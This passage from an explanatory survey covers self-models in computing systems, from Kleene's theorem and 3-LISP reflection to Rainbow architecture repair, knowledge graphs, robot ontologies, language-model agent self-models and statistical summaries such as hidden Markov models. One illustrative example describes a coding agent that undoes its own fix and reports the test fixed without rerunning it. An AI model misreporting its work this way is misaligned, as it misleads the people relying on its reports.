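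Even a perfect score would not have made the description complete, because the network was not required to output about two million further numbers. These connect its 20,100 inputs, one for each position, to 100 units, and Chang and Lipson fixed them at random. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) adds the objection that such networks depend on outside machinery for training and copying.

Neural networks can be part of systems that have complete descriptions of themselves, just as symbolic programs can. A computer runs a neural network as a program, so Kleene's theorem applies to that program, weights included. The program could print every weight even though the network inside it had no access to them, so it matters which part of the system has the description. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that language models have complete access to their own parameters and to the mechanisms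 that run them.

### What the text leaves open

A program with its own complete text may still be unable to determine what it will do. Suppose a checker, H, could take the text of any program and an input, and always correctly output either "stops" or "runs forever". By Kleene's theorem, there would be a program D that obtains its own text, passes it to H, and then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so no such checker can exist. This proof that the halting problem is undecidable relies on D's access to its own text.

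Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* proves the theorem with a program that also does the opposite of what is predicted of it.

The same trick defeats a system that predicts its own actions. Suppose the shop's software predicts every minute whether it will add a server, and an engineer has written it to do the opposite of what it predicts. The prediction will be wrong whatever method the software uses. Simulation would not help either, because a program that simulated its own run to the end and then took one more step would have to run for longer than it does, which is impossible. This is the same regress as before, except that it uses up time instead of storage. Zhang and colleagues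 use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code, but such a program can finish only if something cuts the simulation short.

These results rule out a method that works for every program, but people can still analyse particular programs. The two-line quine, for example, plainly stops. If a server cuts off every request after ten seconds, its software can safely predict that the current request will end within ten seconds. Engineers also rarely write software that does the opposite of what it predicts about itself.

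A program's text also doesn't describe any particular run. The quine prints the same 36 characters on a cool laptop and on an overheating server. Its text does not describe the chip, the contents of memory or the Python interpreter, a much larger program that the two lines need in order to run. A system could add a record of its current state by, for example, using half of its memory to mirror the other half, but that half would then store only information the system already had. Copying also takes time, so the system would have to pause its other work or accept a copy that is slightly out of date.

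### The limits of self-observation

Physics sets limits of its own. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, notes that measurement involves exchanging discrete quanta, which limits how far a physical system can inspect itself. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin take a more general approach in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. By a representation they mean a description encoded as classical data, which is the ordinary kind that a computer file contains. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

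- The system is finite and exchanges a limited number of bits with its environment across a boundary.
- The interaction is weak enough for the system and the environment each to have a definite internal state. In quantum terms, they are not entangled.
- Extracting meaningful information from the boundary requires a physical standard of comparison, called a reference frame, much as measuring a table requires a ruler.

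The proof is a counting argument. The machinery that implements a reference frame has more internal degrees of freedom (independent ways it can vary) than the number of bits the frame reads from the boundary, so the frame cannot take in enough information to count its own parts. The system therefore cannot use the frame to determine how large the frame is or what output it would give for every possible input. Similar limits apply when one reference frame or component examines another, so adding a supervising component, or a supervisor for that component, doesn't remove them.

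For non-quantum machines, the result follows from an older theorem by Moore, which shows that no finite series of tests can determine what function a sealed box computes. Suppose a box has turned on a lamp each of the thousand times someone pressed its button. The box may still contain a counter that will keep the lamp off at the next press.

The theorem rules out using observation to build or confirm a complete self-model. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin state that systems can still have models of themselves, and that one component can use a model of another to influence it. But such models can only be heuristic, meaning that they may be useful but come with no guarantee. Quines are not a counterexample. A programmer put the text into the two-line program, which did not discover it by measurement, and the text does not describe the whole physical machine.

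The paper also concludes that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", which seems much too strong. According to the paper, a system's models of its environment face the same restrictions. A railway map is incomplete, and no number of past journeys can prove that the trains will run tomorrow, but nobody would call the map a confabulation.

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin also argue that a neural network cannot represent whether it is in training, because it has no access to the switch between training and ordinary use. But a network could learn to represent the difference without that access if its inputs during training differ recognisably from those in ordinary use.

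### Complete down to a chosen level

Landauer and Bellman claim to build systems with complete models of themselves, "down to some very low level of detail". That qualification keeps the claim from contradicting the theorem. The knowledge base of a Wrappings system covers every routine, but Landauer and Bellman acknowledge that engineers must judge how finely to divide the program into routines. If engineers rebuilt the shop's software this way, they might write an entry for "sort the results by price" but none for the individual machine instructions that do the sorting.

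Wrappings systems also face a practical version of the regress. Since selecting a routine is itself a posed problem, the system must select a routine for selecting routines, and so on. Landauer's *Infrastructure for Studying Infrastructure* deals with this by supplying a default routine for every step. The default selector is not allowed to choose itself if another selector is available, so engineers can replace it. Some versions cut the recursion short by calling the default routines directly. The system can therefore act without first reasoning about all of its routines.

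However, a self-model that is complete at a chosen level may not stay complete. Landauer and Bellman's "Get Stuck" theorems set limits on any system with a fixed set of ways to represent things. Landauer's outline of the argument starts from the fact that the number of structures of a given size is limited. With ten symbols, for example, there are a million expressions of length six. A system that has to distinguish ten million situations will need some expressions of at least seven symbols.

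Distinguishing ten times as many situations takes only one extra symbol, but the number of situations grows quickly. If each of 50 components can be in any of ten states, there are 10⁵⁰ combinations. A full record of how they change could need 50 more symbols every second. Eventually the expressions become too long for the system to use, or at least to use in time.

New symbols help for a while. The shop's software might shorten many of its records by adopting a single symbol for "the Friday evening rush", but there are only so many short names. Landauer accepts that changing the symbol system only postpones the problem, although the delay may be long enough for a given application. The system also has to discard things, and one process Landauer proposes is "constructive forgetting", in which a system merges some of its terms and removes others.

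The counting argument applies to anything stored in a finite number of bits, though Landauer presents it as a difficulty for symbol systems. A neural network with a fixed number of weights, each of limited precision, has a finite number of possible settings. Statistical summaries avoid the growth by discarding detail from the start. The haulage firm's bell curve has two parameters whether the firm has recorded a hundred journeys or a million.

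### Completeness as a condition

Nothing would qualify as a self-model if it had to represent the whole physical system. Requiring completeness only down to a chosen level could let almost anything qualify, because a designer can choose the level to suit the model. For example, a phone's moisture flag would qualify because it is a complete model of whether the charging port is wet.

Requiring a self-model to contain the program's full text would be a definite condition that some systems meet, but it would favour systems with less useful self-models. It would admit the quine, which represents all 36 of its characters but only prints them, and exclude the shop's forecasting software, which has no record of having a database but can warn the engineers about a busy evening.

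Self-models therefore cannot be required to be complete, whether they consist of symbols, averages or weights. An omission is a flaw in a self-model when the system needs the missing information. The forecasting software needs no record of the database until someone asks it why searches are slow.

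## Symbolic self-models: descriptions of components and their relations

To explain why searches are slow, the shop's software needs a record that search depends on the database. A symbolic self-model can store that fact as a statement with named parts. The software can look up the statement, combine it with others and correct it without changing the rest. Researchers have built or proposed such models for single programs, groups of servers, robots and AI agents.

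### Programs that inspect their own execution

Most programs have no access to their own execution. The shop's search program can look up the price of a lamp, but not which step it will perform next or what caused it to start the current one. That information is in the interpreter, the software that carries out the program's instructions. Smith's (1982) MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, showed how to give a program access to it.

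Smith's language, 3-LISP, uses two structures to describe a running program. The environment lists the names the program is using and their current values. The continuation describes what remains to be done after the current step. A program can call a "reflective procedure", which receives both structures as data and can change them, then resume the program with the changes in place.

Suppose a program is about to average the waiting times of customers who visited a shop in the last minute, but there were none, so it will divide by zero. A reflective procedure could find the count of 0 in the environment and the division in the continuation, replace the division with an instruction to print "no customers", and let the program continue.

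The procedure has to step outside the computation to examine it, so it works on a description of the program as it was a moment earlier. Examining the procedure would require a second procedure outside the first. Smith therefore defines 3-LISP as an infinite tower of levels, each of which runs the level below, and shows that a finite machine can still implement it. As with the shop's component table, the regress is harmless because a program goes up only as many levels as it needs.

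Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, including itself, but the simulation need not affect the computer running it. Smith wanted a description with a causal connection to the activity it describes, so that information passes from the activity to the description and the description in turn affects the activity. Smith compared this to learning from a canoeing accident. A canoeist can't work out why the boat capsized if she has forgotten what she was doing just before she fell in, and working it out doesn't help her if she paddles the same way next time.

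Maes, in *Computational reflection*, calls a system's internal structures causally connected to what they represent if a change in either leads to a corresponding change in the other. For example, a robot may keep a record of its arm's position. If somebody pushes the arm, the record changes, and if the robot's software changes the record, the arm moves.

Maes concludes that whatever a causally connected system represents about itself is always accurate. This holds only while the connection works, and it can fail, for example when a position sensor slips. Errors are less likely in 3-LISP, where the description comes from the same machinery that runs the program, but that machinery can have bugs too.

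Even with a perfect connection, somebody has to choose the terms of the description. Smith points out that the idea of an environment belongs to one theory of how LISP works. The lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions that is closely related to LISP, does not use it. A language built on a different theory would give its programs different objects to inspect, although the programs might behave identically. Maes adds that some kernel of the system must always stay out of reach, because a system can modify itself only so far and still run.

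### Architecture models at runtime

An architecture model lists a system's components, the connections between them and a few properties of each. *mRUBiS* (2018), which presents a test case for self-repairing software, notes that many researchers consider software architecture the right level of detail for a runtime model. The shop's engineers, for example, want to know which component is overloaded, and a list of every variable in every program would not help them much.

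*Rainbow* (Garlan, Cheng and colleagues, 2004) describes a framework that keeps such a model in use while the system runs. In the first example, web browsers and similar clients send requests to groups of servers. The model records each server's load, the bandwidth of each connection and the response time each client experiences. It also contains rules the system must follow, such as that every client must connect to exactly one server group. A repair that left a client without a connection would break this rule.

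Rainbow repeats four steps:

1. **Monitor.** Probes in the running system measure quantities such as load and bandwidth. Gauges combine the measurements and update the model.
2. **Compare.** An evaluator periodically checks the model against its constraints. One constraint is that each client's response time must stay below a set maximum.
3. **Choose a repair.** If a client's response time is too long, Rainbow runs the repair strategy attached to that constraint. The strategy first checks the load on the client's server group and, if it is too high, adds a server. Otherwise it checks the bandwidth between the client and the group and, if that is too low, moves the client to a better group.
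4. **Apply it.** A translation layer converts the repair into operations on actual machines, and other programs, called effectors, carry them out.

Garlan and colleagues tested this by overloading a network of five routers and eleven machines that was supposed to keep every client's delay below two seconds. Without repairs, once a client's delay rose above two seconds, it stayed there for the rest of the run, which lasted about half an hour. With repairs, the delays soon returned to normal. Rainbow took several seconds to detect a problem and several more to fix it. In a second example, a videoconference, two adaptations took about 2.1 and 2.7 seconds. Garlan and colleagues conclude that the approach is best suited to system-wide repairs and longer-term trends.

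Rainbow runs outside the web service it repairs, so its model is a self-model only if the two are considered one system. This separation lets engineers add Rainbow to an old program without having its source code, and reuse most of Rainbow's code. Of the prototype's 102,000 lines, only about 1,800 were specific to the two examples.

The first experiment compared repairs with no repairs, so it doesn't show whether the benefit came from the explicit model. A later study provides a better comparison because it started with DCAS, a commercial system that already adapted itself without such a model. DCAS collects data from large numbers of devices at renewable energy plants. In *Evolving an Adaptive Industrial Software System to Use Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation* (2013), Cámara, Correia and colleagues removed the system's built-in adaptation and connected it to Rainbow instead.

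They ran each version for 40 minutes with 100 streams of data. After ten minutes, they slowed a quarter of the streams by two seconds and kept them slow for ten minutes. Throughput fell from between 200 and 250 requests a second to below 50. The original DCAS did not recover until the slowdown ended, and neither did a Rainbow version whose strategies copied the original's behaviour. A third version used more aggressive strategies and was back to normal about 200 seconds into the slowdown, though it ran more processes.

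The faster recovery therefore came from better strategies, since the two Rainbow versions used the same kind of model. Rainbow's advantage was that its strategies were in one place and easy to change. Revising them took minutes, whereas engineers typically spent about two working days tuning the original DCAS at each new site. However, Cámara and colleagues first had to spend 91 hours customising Rainbow, 20 of them on the architecture model, and another 145 hours preparing DCAS. Assuming eight-hour working days, this took as long as tuning the original at about fifteen sites. *Incorporating Architecture-Based Self-Adaptation into an Adaptive Industrial Software System* (2015) describes how the same group later used Rainbow to bring in extra machines automatically when the existing ones could not cope, a job that DCAS had left to people.

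### The shop as a knowledge graph

Rainbow's model is designed for a particular set of repairs. A knowledge graph is more general. It is a set of statements that each link two named things by a named relation, and software can use them to answer questions that nobody anticipated when writing them. 3-LISP has no equivalent of these statements. Smith concedes that a 3-LISP program can set *x* to 3, or test whether *x* is 3, but cannot state that *x* is 3.

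In a graph of software components, the nodes might be services, databases, machines, versions of programs and the functions that the software performs. Common relations include "calls", "runs on" and "provides". Suppose that the shop's engineers have installed a standby database, which keeps a copy of the records but receives no requests from the other components. Eight statements then describe the shop:

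```
gateway     calls      search
gateway     calls      checkout
search      calls      database
checkout    calls      database
search      provides   product search
checkout    provides   purchasing
database    provides   record storage
standby     provides   record storage
```

Software can extract many of these statements automatically. A program that reads the source code of search might find a line that connects to the address stored in a setting called RECORDS. This shows that search calls something, but not what. The shop's configuration file sets RECORDS to the database's address, so the program can combine the two facts to infer "search calls database".

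A third source is the trace, a record of the path that one request took through the system. The gateway gives each request an identifier, and every component that handles the request logs the identifier and passes it on. Software can then collect the log entries with the same identifier and work out which component called which.

Each source has gaps. Source code can contain calls that no request ever triggers, and a week of traces will miss a call that checkout makes only during the annual stock count. Neither helps much with the "provides" statements. The code may not identify any group of routines as "purchasing", so somebody usually has to decide what the functions are and which components provide them.

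Suppose an engineer asks what would fail if the database failed. The software looks for every statement in which something calls the database, and finds search and checkout. It then looks for anything that calls those two, and finds the gateway. Nothing calls the gateway, so the software stops there. Its answer is that search, checkout and the gateway would fail, but the standby would not.

This relies on a rule that a component fails whenever something it calls fails. The rule is reasonable for search and checkout, which need the database for everything they do. But it also implies that the gateway would fail if search alone failed, when the gateway could still pass purchases to checkout. If the engineers noticed this problem, they could fix it by adding a stricter relation, "cannot work without", and following only those links.

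The software finds replaceable components by looking for two that provide the same function. The database and the standby both provide record storage, so either could replace the other. The graph contains no substitute for search or checkout. The query leaves out the gateway because the graph has no "provides" statement about it, so the result doesn't show whether the gateway could be replaced.

In both cases, the software can display the statements it used, and an engineer who doubts the answer can check them one at a time. This is what Schubert wanted from an explicit self-model. The graph also meets the conditions set out earlier for a self-model if the shop's software runs these queries itself, for example to decide when to switch to the standby, but not if only engineers run them.

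### Self-sustaining software systems

In *Self-sustaining Software Systems (S4)*, Cabrera, Paleyes and Lawrence (2024) propose using a knowledge graph in systems that analyse and maintain themselves. They argue that existing self-adaptive systems learn mainly from their own interactions and store what they learn in black-box models, so people find it hard to understand why a system made a change. The documents that explain a system's purpose are also difficult to navigate and are not directly linked to the running software.

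The graph in S4 has two layers. The schema layer defines the kinds of things and relations that can appear, such as "service", "requirement" and "calls", and the data layer holds the facts, such as "search calls database". The graph includes users' requirements and designers' decisions as well as components, so it could record reasons that wouldn't appear in code or traces. For example, it could record that the shop has a standby because the company promised that customers could always see their orders.

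Three software agents would connect the graph to the rest of the system:

- The System2KG agent would translate data from the running system into new facts for the graph.
- The KG2LLM agent would supply those facts to a language model that specialises in this particular system. The language model could suggest additions to the graph in return.
- The Adaptive agent would watch the graph and the system's data for changes, decide what to do, apply the decision to the system and monitor the result.

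System2KG and the Adaptive agent together would provide the two directions of a causal connection.

S4 is meant to aid interpretability by letting people examine the graph to see how the system is built, or ask the language model questions in ordinary language. Asking the model is more convenient but less reliable, because it might give an answer that the graph doesn't support. Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that language models hallucinate and can give different answers to the same question.

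Cabrera and colleagues did not test any of this in their position paper, and they leave prototypes to future work. They identify the automatic updating of the graph as an open problem, partly because modern services hide their data behind interfaces. They propose that components exchange data through shared records that other software can inspect, but somebody would still have to turn the raw data into facts. For example, if the shop's log shows that one query took 210 milliseconds, it isn't obvious whether any statement in the graph should change, or which one.

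### Robots that check whether they can do a task

A robot can use a graph of this kind to check whether it can still do its job. The graph's schema is usually called an ontology, an explicit account of the kinds of thing in a domain and how they can be related. Sijs, Hernandez-Corbato and colleagues (2024) observe in *Can I do it?* that information about how well a robot performs a task is normally only in engineering reports, which the robot can't consult. They want to put this information in a form the robot can use while working.

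One example is a fire brigade's robot that searches a house for victims. It can search with a camera and software that detects people in images, or with a microphone and speech recognition. The camera works better in daylight, and the microphone when the house is dark and quiet.

The robot's ontology describes what each component needs to work properly and how accurate its output is. It also groups components into configurations and relates these to tasks. Sijs and colleagues use a hypergraph, in which a single link can join any number of nodes. An ordinary graph is awkward for this because a configuration may involve many things and each link joins only two.

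When someone gives the robot a task, it can find the configurations that serve the task, discard those that don't suit the current conditions, and check whether any that remain are accurate enough. For example, if the house is dark and a fire alarm is ringing, the robot can't rely on its camera or microphone, so it should answer that it can't do the search, even though none of its parts is broken. That answer may change if the alarm stops.

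Sijs and colleagues implemented their method on a real robot. They report that the robot could answer questions about whether it could do a specific task with the desired performance. It based its answers on continuous assessments of how well each component was working and on a fixed description of how the components fit together.

Earlier robots used an ontology called TOMASys, which describes the functions of a system's components so that the system can detect failures and reconfigure itself. Aguado, Rossi and Sanz (2023), in *Sys-Self, Systems That Know What They Are (Doing)*, report extending TOMASys and applying it to an underwater robot, a mining robot and a mobile robot at a university. They measured its effect on the robots' performance and found that OWL, a standard language for writing ontologies, limited what they could express and how large their models could grow. They now propose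 to base their models on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures and the mappings between them.

Sijs and colleagues have a different objection to TOMASys: it uses numerical measures of a component's quality only to decide whether the component is available. Suppose smoke in a room reduces a camera's detection rate from 95% to 60%. Such a scheme would treat the camera as either available or unavailable, depending on the designer's threshold. But a robot might be able to find a large piece of furniture with the degraded camera and still miss an unconscious child.

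An ontology's contents matter as much as its format. Aguado and colleagues reviewed robots that use ontologies at runtime and found that most lacked a full account of their own engineering, including how their components interact and what alternatives are available. Such a robot might detect that its camera has failed but be unable to infer that it could use its microphone instead.

### Explicit self-models for language-model agents

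A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, a memory and software that controls what happens next. It can describe itself at any time, but the description may have little to do with how it behaves, as with model X and its web pages.

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, deals with this problem by keeping the self-model outside the language model. The design, called SARSI, has eleven fields, and each takes its contents from a specified source. Five of them are:

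| Field | Question it answers | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent am I? | Signed manifest and register of releases |
| Competence | What can I do reliably? | Hidden benchmarks and verified tasks |
| Task state | What is happening now? | Scheduler and task database |
| Authority | What may I do? | Policy software, tool register and credential service |
| Development | How have I changed? | Audit log and evaluation reports |

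The language model can interpret these fields and propose changes, but only separate, protected services can write the authoritative values. If the model writes that it has become good at tax returns, its competence field does not change until verified results support the claim. Each important claim carries a confidence level, the evidence for and against it, and a label such as "observed", "inferred" or "assumed". The labels are meant to prevent the system from later treating a guess as a fact.

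The self-model also has versions. After an upgrade, the agent should be able to tell which abilities and permissions it has kept, which are new and which no longer apply. For example, an agent may have passed its tests with an old version of a spreadsheet tool, but the results may not hold for the new one. In Yang's design, estimates of ability carry less weight or require new tests after such changes, and the agent should become less confident when evidence is old or contradictory.

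In Yang's SARSI design, the agent retrieves the relevant part of its self-model before starting a task and checks whether the task falls within its scope and permissions. It can then do the work, use a tool, ask a question or hand the task to another agent. Afterwards, it compares the predicted success, cost and risk with what happened. The design would easily meet the conditions for a self-model, including the marker that distinguishes the agent from others, but Yang reports no implementation. Yang also cites narrower systems that use self-knowledge, such as MetaCogAgent, which chooses a specialist agent for each task by combining records of past performance with an assessment of the current task.

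Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, recommend something similar but describe it in much less detail. They divide an agent's model of the world into seven parts, one of which is a self-model covering its capabilities, the limits of its knowledge and its uncertainty. They argue that this information is fragmentary in present agents and suggest moving it into an explicit "capability registry" that the language model could read and update. The language model would propose actions, and symbolic software would check them against the agent's explicit models before the agent acted.

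An example of a coding agent shows why an explicit record might help. To fix a failing test, the agent changes a "<" in the code to "<=". The test then fails for a different reason, and while making a second edit the agent accidentally restores the original "<". It reports that it has fixed the test without running it again. Each step might look reasonable in isolation, but the agent has no model of its first edit, so it can't detect that the second one undid it.

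Upreti and colleagues use the example as an illustration, and they recommend the registry but did not test it. They predict that agents with explicit, well-maintained models will do better on measures such as noticing their own failures, even when they complete the same number of tasks as other agents.

Experiments have tested language models that lack such a registry. Upreti and colleagues cite MIRROR, a benchmark that its developers ran on sixteen models from eight laboratories. The models' self-knowledge often failed to carry over to new areas or to change in response to feedback. The models could also have signals about their own reliability but fail to use them when choosing what to do.

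This last result suggests that an agent could ignore even an accurate registry, just as it ignores its own signals. Both designs try to prevent this by making some checks compulsory. For example, if Yang's policy software withholds permission to send an email, the agent can't send it, regardless of the language model's assessment of its own abilities.

### What symbolic self-models do badly

Symbolic self-models go out of date without showing any sign of it. Suppose the shop extracts its graph every Sunday night, and on Friday the engineers add a product recommendation service that reads from the database. On Saturday, the query about a database failure will still return only search, checkout and the gateway, because the graph has no statement that the new service depends on the database. An engineer who checks the statements behind that answer will find nothing wrong, since they are all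 true.

Like Schubert's household robot, the software can't treat a missing record as proof that something is false. Maes gives the example of MYCIN, a medical expert system with a rule that if it had no information on whether anything was interfering with a patient's bleeding, it should conclude that nothing was. That is safe only after the system has tried every other way to find out, so its developers had to add code to make such rules run last. Similarly, the shop's software should conclude that nothing else uses the database only if it has extracted the graph since the last change to the system.

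3-LISP avoids this problem by producing its description on demand, and Wrappings avoids it by running the system from its own model. Most systems have to rely on monitoring, which keeps a model current only for the properties someone chose to monitor. For example, Rainbow's probes continually update the model's value for a server's load, but they don't add properties that the model's designers left out.

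A model's categories limit what it can explain as well as what it can record. Rainbow's strategy for slow responses checks for two causes, overloaded servers and low bandwidth, which the developers identified by analysing the system mathematically. If a bug in the servers' code is slowing responses, both checks may come back normal, and the strategy then ends without making a repair. Rainbow can detect the slow responses, but nothing in its model represents the bug, so a person has to find the cause and add a new property or strategy.

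Symbolic models are also weak at handling quantities. They can contain numbers, as Rainbow's does, but their rules often do little more than compare a number with a threshold. A graph made up only of links contains even less quantitative information. The link "search calls database" is the same whether search sends one query a day or a thousand a second. The shop's graph lists the standby as a replacement for the database because both provide record storage, but the standby might be far too slow for a busy evening. To detect that before switching over, the software would need information about how the standby behaves under load.

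## Statistical self-models: summaries of behaviour

A system usually has to measure a component to learn how it behaves under load. Keeping every measurement would soon leave it with too many to use, so it keeps a summary, such as an average, a distribution or a fitted probability model. *I Think Therefore You Are* (Esterle and Brown, 2020) describes self-models that range from a record of the current battery level to models that combine several kinds of feedback from several sources. Esterle and Brown expect a system to reason about these models and use them to improve its performance. The richer models hold more information about how behaviour changes over time, but none needs a list of the system's parts.

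### Single values and running averages

The simplest summary is a single tracked value, such as the battery reading a laptop uses to decide when to dim its screen. Each new reading overwrites the last, so the laptop can't tell from the stored value whether the battery is draining faster than usual.

A running average preserves some of the past without storing the individual readings. Suppose the online shop's software times every database query. It stores a mean of 48 milliseconds (ms) and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the readings spread around the mean, of 12 ms. It raises an alarm if a reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean. One query then takes 185 ms:

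(185 − 48) / 12 ≈ 11.4

The reading is about 11.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the software raises the alarm. It then updates the mean, giving the new reading a weight of 0.1 and the old mean a weight of 0.9:

0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 185 = 61.7

The stored mean is now 61.7 ms, and the software can discard the reading. The reading's influence on the mean shrinks by a tenth with each later query, so after 22 more queries about 10% of it remains.

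The alarm indicates that something unusual has happened, but not what caused it. A failing database disk, an unusually complicated query from search, or a backup slowing the machine down could each produce a reading of 185 ms. The summary doesn't represent the disk, search or the backup, so the software can't use it to identify the cause or predict whether restarting the database would help. The shop's knowledge graph has the opposite weakness, since nothing in it indicates that 185 ms is slow.

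For some decisions, a high percentile or a maximum is a more useful summary than an average. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, can recommend how much processor time and memory each program should have. In 2019 it based these recommendations on a histogram of eight days of use that gave more weight to newer samples (Malinowska and Chylek, 2019, *Deep Dive Autoscaling SIG*). For processor time, it recommended roughly the 90th percentile, a level that the program exceeded only 10% of the time. For memory, it recommended roughly the maximum. The higher setting for memory makes sense because a program that runs out of memory may stop, while one that is short of processor time slows down.

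Google has a similar system, in which recommenders read a log of past use and propose new limits. Some of them use only a moving window of recent data. When *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) described the system, the jobs it managed accounted for over 48% of the computing resources used across Google's machines. People who set limits by hand tend to ask for more than a job needs, because a job that exceeds its limit may slow down or stop. According to *Autopilot*, the system mainly aims to reduce this waste while minimising the risk that jobs slow down or stop.

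### A phone's charging routine

A learned profile relates behaviour to circumstances such as time and place. An iPhone learns its daily charging routine and uses it to predict when it will be plugged in for a long time. It then delays charging past 80%, which reduces battery wear because the battery spends less time full, according to Apple's *About Charge Limit and Optimized Battery Charging on iPhone*. An average charge level would be no use for this, because the phone has to predict how long it will stay plugged in.

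According to Apple's *If Optimized Battery Charging doesn't activate*, the phone needs at least 14 days to learn its owner's charging routine, and the feature works only in places where the phone has been charged at least nine times for five hours or more. It doesn't activate when the owner is travelling or charges the phone at irregular times.

The profile is about both the phone and its owner. It reflects the owner's bedtime, but the phone uses the profile to predict when it will be connected to a charger and to control its own charging. That use makes the profile partly about the phone, by the earlier test that what a representation is about depends partly on how it is used.

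### Modes that no sensor measures

A hidden Markov model describes behaviour as a sequence of modes that the system can't observe directly. It stores a list of modes, the probability of moving from each mode to each other mode at the next step, and the probability of each kind of reading in each mode. The next mode depends only on the present one.

Suppose the shop's database is always in one of two modes, normal or overloaded. From one query to the next, a normal database becomes overloaded with probability 0.05, and an overloaded one stays overloaded with probability 0.8. A query is slow 5% of the time in normal mode and 70% of the time in overloaded mode. If the database was certainly normal a moment ago and the next query is slow, the probability that it is now overloaded is

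(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.42

If the next query is slow too, the probability rises to about 0.89. The software could ignore a single slow query and act only after a second in a row.

Fox, Ghallab and colleagues (2006), in *Robot Introspection through Learned Hidden Markov Models*, learned a model of this kind for a robot crossing a cluttered laboratory with people walking about. Roboticists may not know how their own robot will behave as a whole, because they design it in modules, and models of the modules seldom combine into a model of what the whole robot does in a changing environment. Fox and colleagues therefore built their model by observing the robot.

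The researchers recorded 58 runs of about 10 metres, sampling 16 variables five times a second, and condensed the data into eight features such as speed, clutter and total rotation. One algorithm grouped similar readings, and another adjusted the model's probabilities until no further change made the recorded runs more likely. People watching the robot supplied rough labels for some of its behaviour, including "progress", "hesitation" and "search". At this stage the researchers were evaluating the model and the robot did not act on it, so it was a model of the robot but not yet a self-model.

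In a second study, *Using Learned Action Models in Execution Monitoring*, Fox, Gough and Long (2006) used such a model to detect failures. A robot's sensors cannot do this on their own. A wheel sensor measures rotation, for example, but judging whether the task is going well requires comparing the readings with what normally happens. In the study, a small robot turned on the spot, taking photographs for a panorama. The researchers recorded 50 normal training runs, 20 normal test runs in a different laboratory, and 40 runs with one of four induced faults.

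For each run, the researchers found the sequence of modes that best explained the readings. One measure tracked whether the probability of that sequence strayed outside its range in the training runs. Another tracked whether the robot spent too much or too little time in any mode. The first detected 24 of the 40 faults, the second detected 30, and the two together detected 33. On the 20 normal test runs, the first gave two false alarms and the second gave one.

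The two measures together detected every case in which the robot lost its radio connection, was stuck or was slowed by friction. When the robot was stuck, its readings barely changed, and the model fitted them extremely well as one repeating mode. The alarm therefore had to respond to unusually high probabilities as well as unusually low ones. In the fourth fault, the front of the robot was propped up so that its wheels turned without turning the robot. The measures detected only three of these ten cases, because the wheel sensors still recorded a normal turn.

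These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Fox, Gough and Long fitted the model to the faulty runs as well as the normal ones and chose the alarm thresholds after seeing the normal test runs. Such a model can also be useful when nothing is wrong. In *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should always be able to identify what it is doing, including during the ordinary steps of a task.

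### Predicting the next reading

A system can also use a model of its behaviour to predict its next state, then measure the prediction's error. *Multi-sensorial generative and descriptive self-awareness models for autonomous systems* (Regazzoni, Marcenaro and colleagues, 2020) describes a vehicle that does this with its steering angle, power consumption and rotor speed, and the rate at which each changes.

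The vehicle's first model predicts that these readings will stay the same apart from small random variations. It fails whenever the vehicle does something that changes them more than that, but the errors help build a better model. A clustering algorithm groups situations in which the readings changed in similar ways, and the vehicle stores the typical change for each group. The groups act much like the modes of a hidden Markov model. The new model predicts which group the vehicle will be in next, then uses that group's typical change to predict the readings.

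The vehicle measures surprise on a scale from 0 to 1:

surprise = √(1 − overlap)

The overlap is 1 if the predicted and observed probability distributions are identical, and 0 if they have nothing in common. As a simplified example, suppose the model gives a 90% chance of driving straight and a 10% chance of turning, while the sensor readings indicate the reverse. The overlap is √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, so the surprise is √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63. Regazzoni and colleagues treat any surprise above 0.5 as abnormal. They chose 0.5 because it is the middle of the scale, so it doesn't correspond to any particular rate of false alarms.

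In their case study, the vehicle drove a reference route around a closed area. The first model gave high surprise scores throughout, and the vehicle used the errors to build a second model. Regazzoni and colleagues then tested the second model on the reference route and on an "abnormal" one, where the vehicle had to steer around an obstacle. Avoiding the obstacle was correct behaviour, so a high score need not indicate a fault. In the full design, the vehicle keeps several models, uses whichever has the smallest errors, and builds another if none fits.

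### A processor's power use

Prediction is most useful when it helps a system choose between actions. Donyanavard, Rahmani and colleagues built a controller that adjusts a mobile processor's frequency to keep its power use close to a target (*Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness*, 2020). They designed it using a model of how power responds to frequency, which they fitted to measurements and call a self-model.

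A straight line, the simplest model, fits badly because much of a chip's power use is proportional to frequency multiplied by the square of the voltage, and this chip needs a higher voltage at higher frequencies. It runs at 0.90 volts at 800 MHz and 1.25 volts at 1,600 MHz, so doubling the frequency multiplies this part of the power by about 3.9.

Donyanavard and colleagues divided the frequencies into three ranges and fitted a separate straight line to each. In their design analysis, a controller based on one line for all frequencies had a mean squared error of 0.175, while the three specialised controllers had errors between 0.0004 and 0.031. They then ran three programs on the real chip, changing the power target every 20 seconds. Compared with the single-line controller, the controller combining all three exceeded the target by 12% less on two programs and by 1% less on the third, which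 had the most variable workload. It also responded to target changes in less than half the time. Power control improved much less than the model's accuracy, partly because the workload also affects power.

### Calibration as a summary of behaviour

Some systems also estimate how often they are right. When the neural network that sorts photographs into rainy and dry labels one "rainy" with 90% confidence, it is in effect predicting that it will be right on nine out of ten photographs that it labels with that confidence. A system is perfectly calibrated if its stated confidence always matches its accuracy in this way:

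Pr(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

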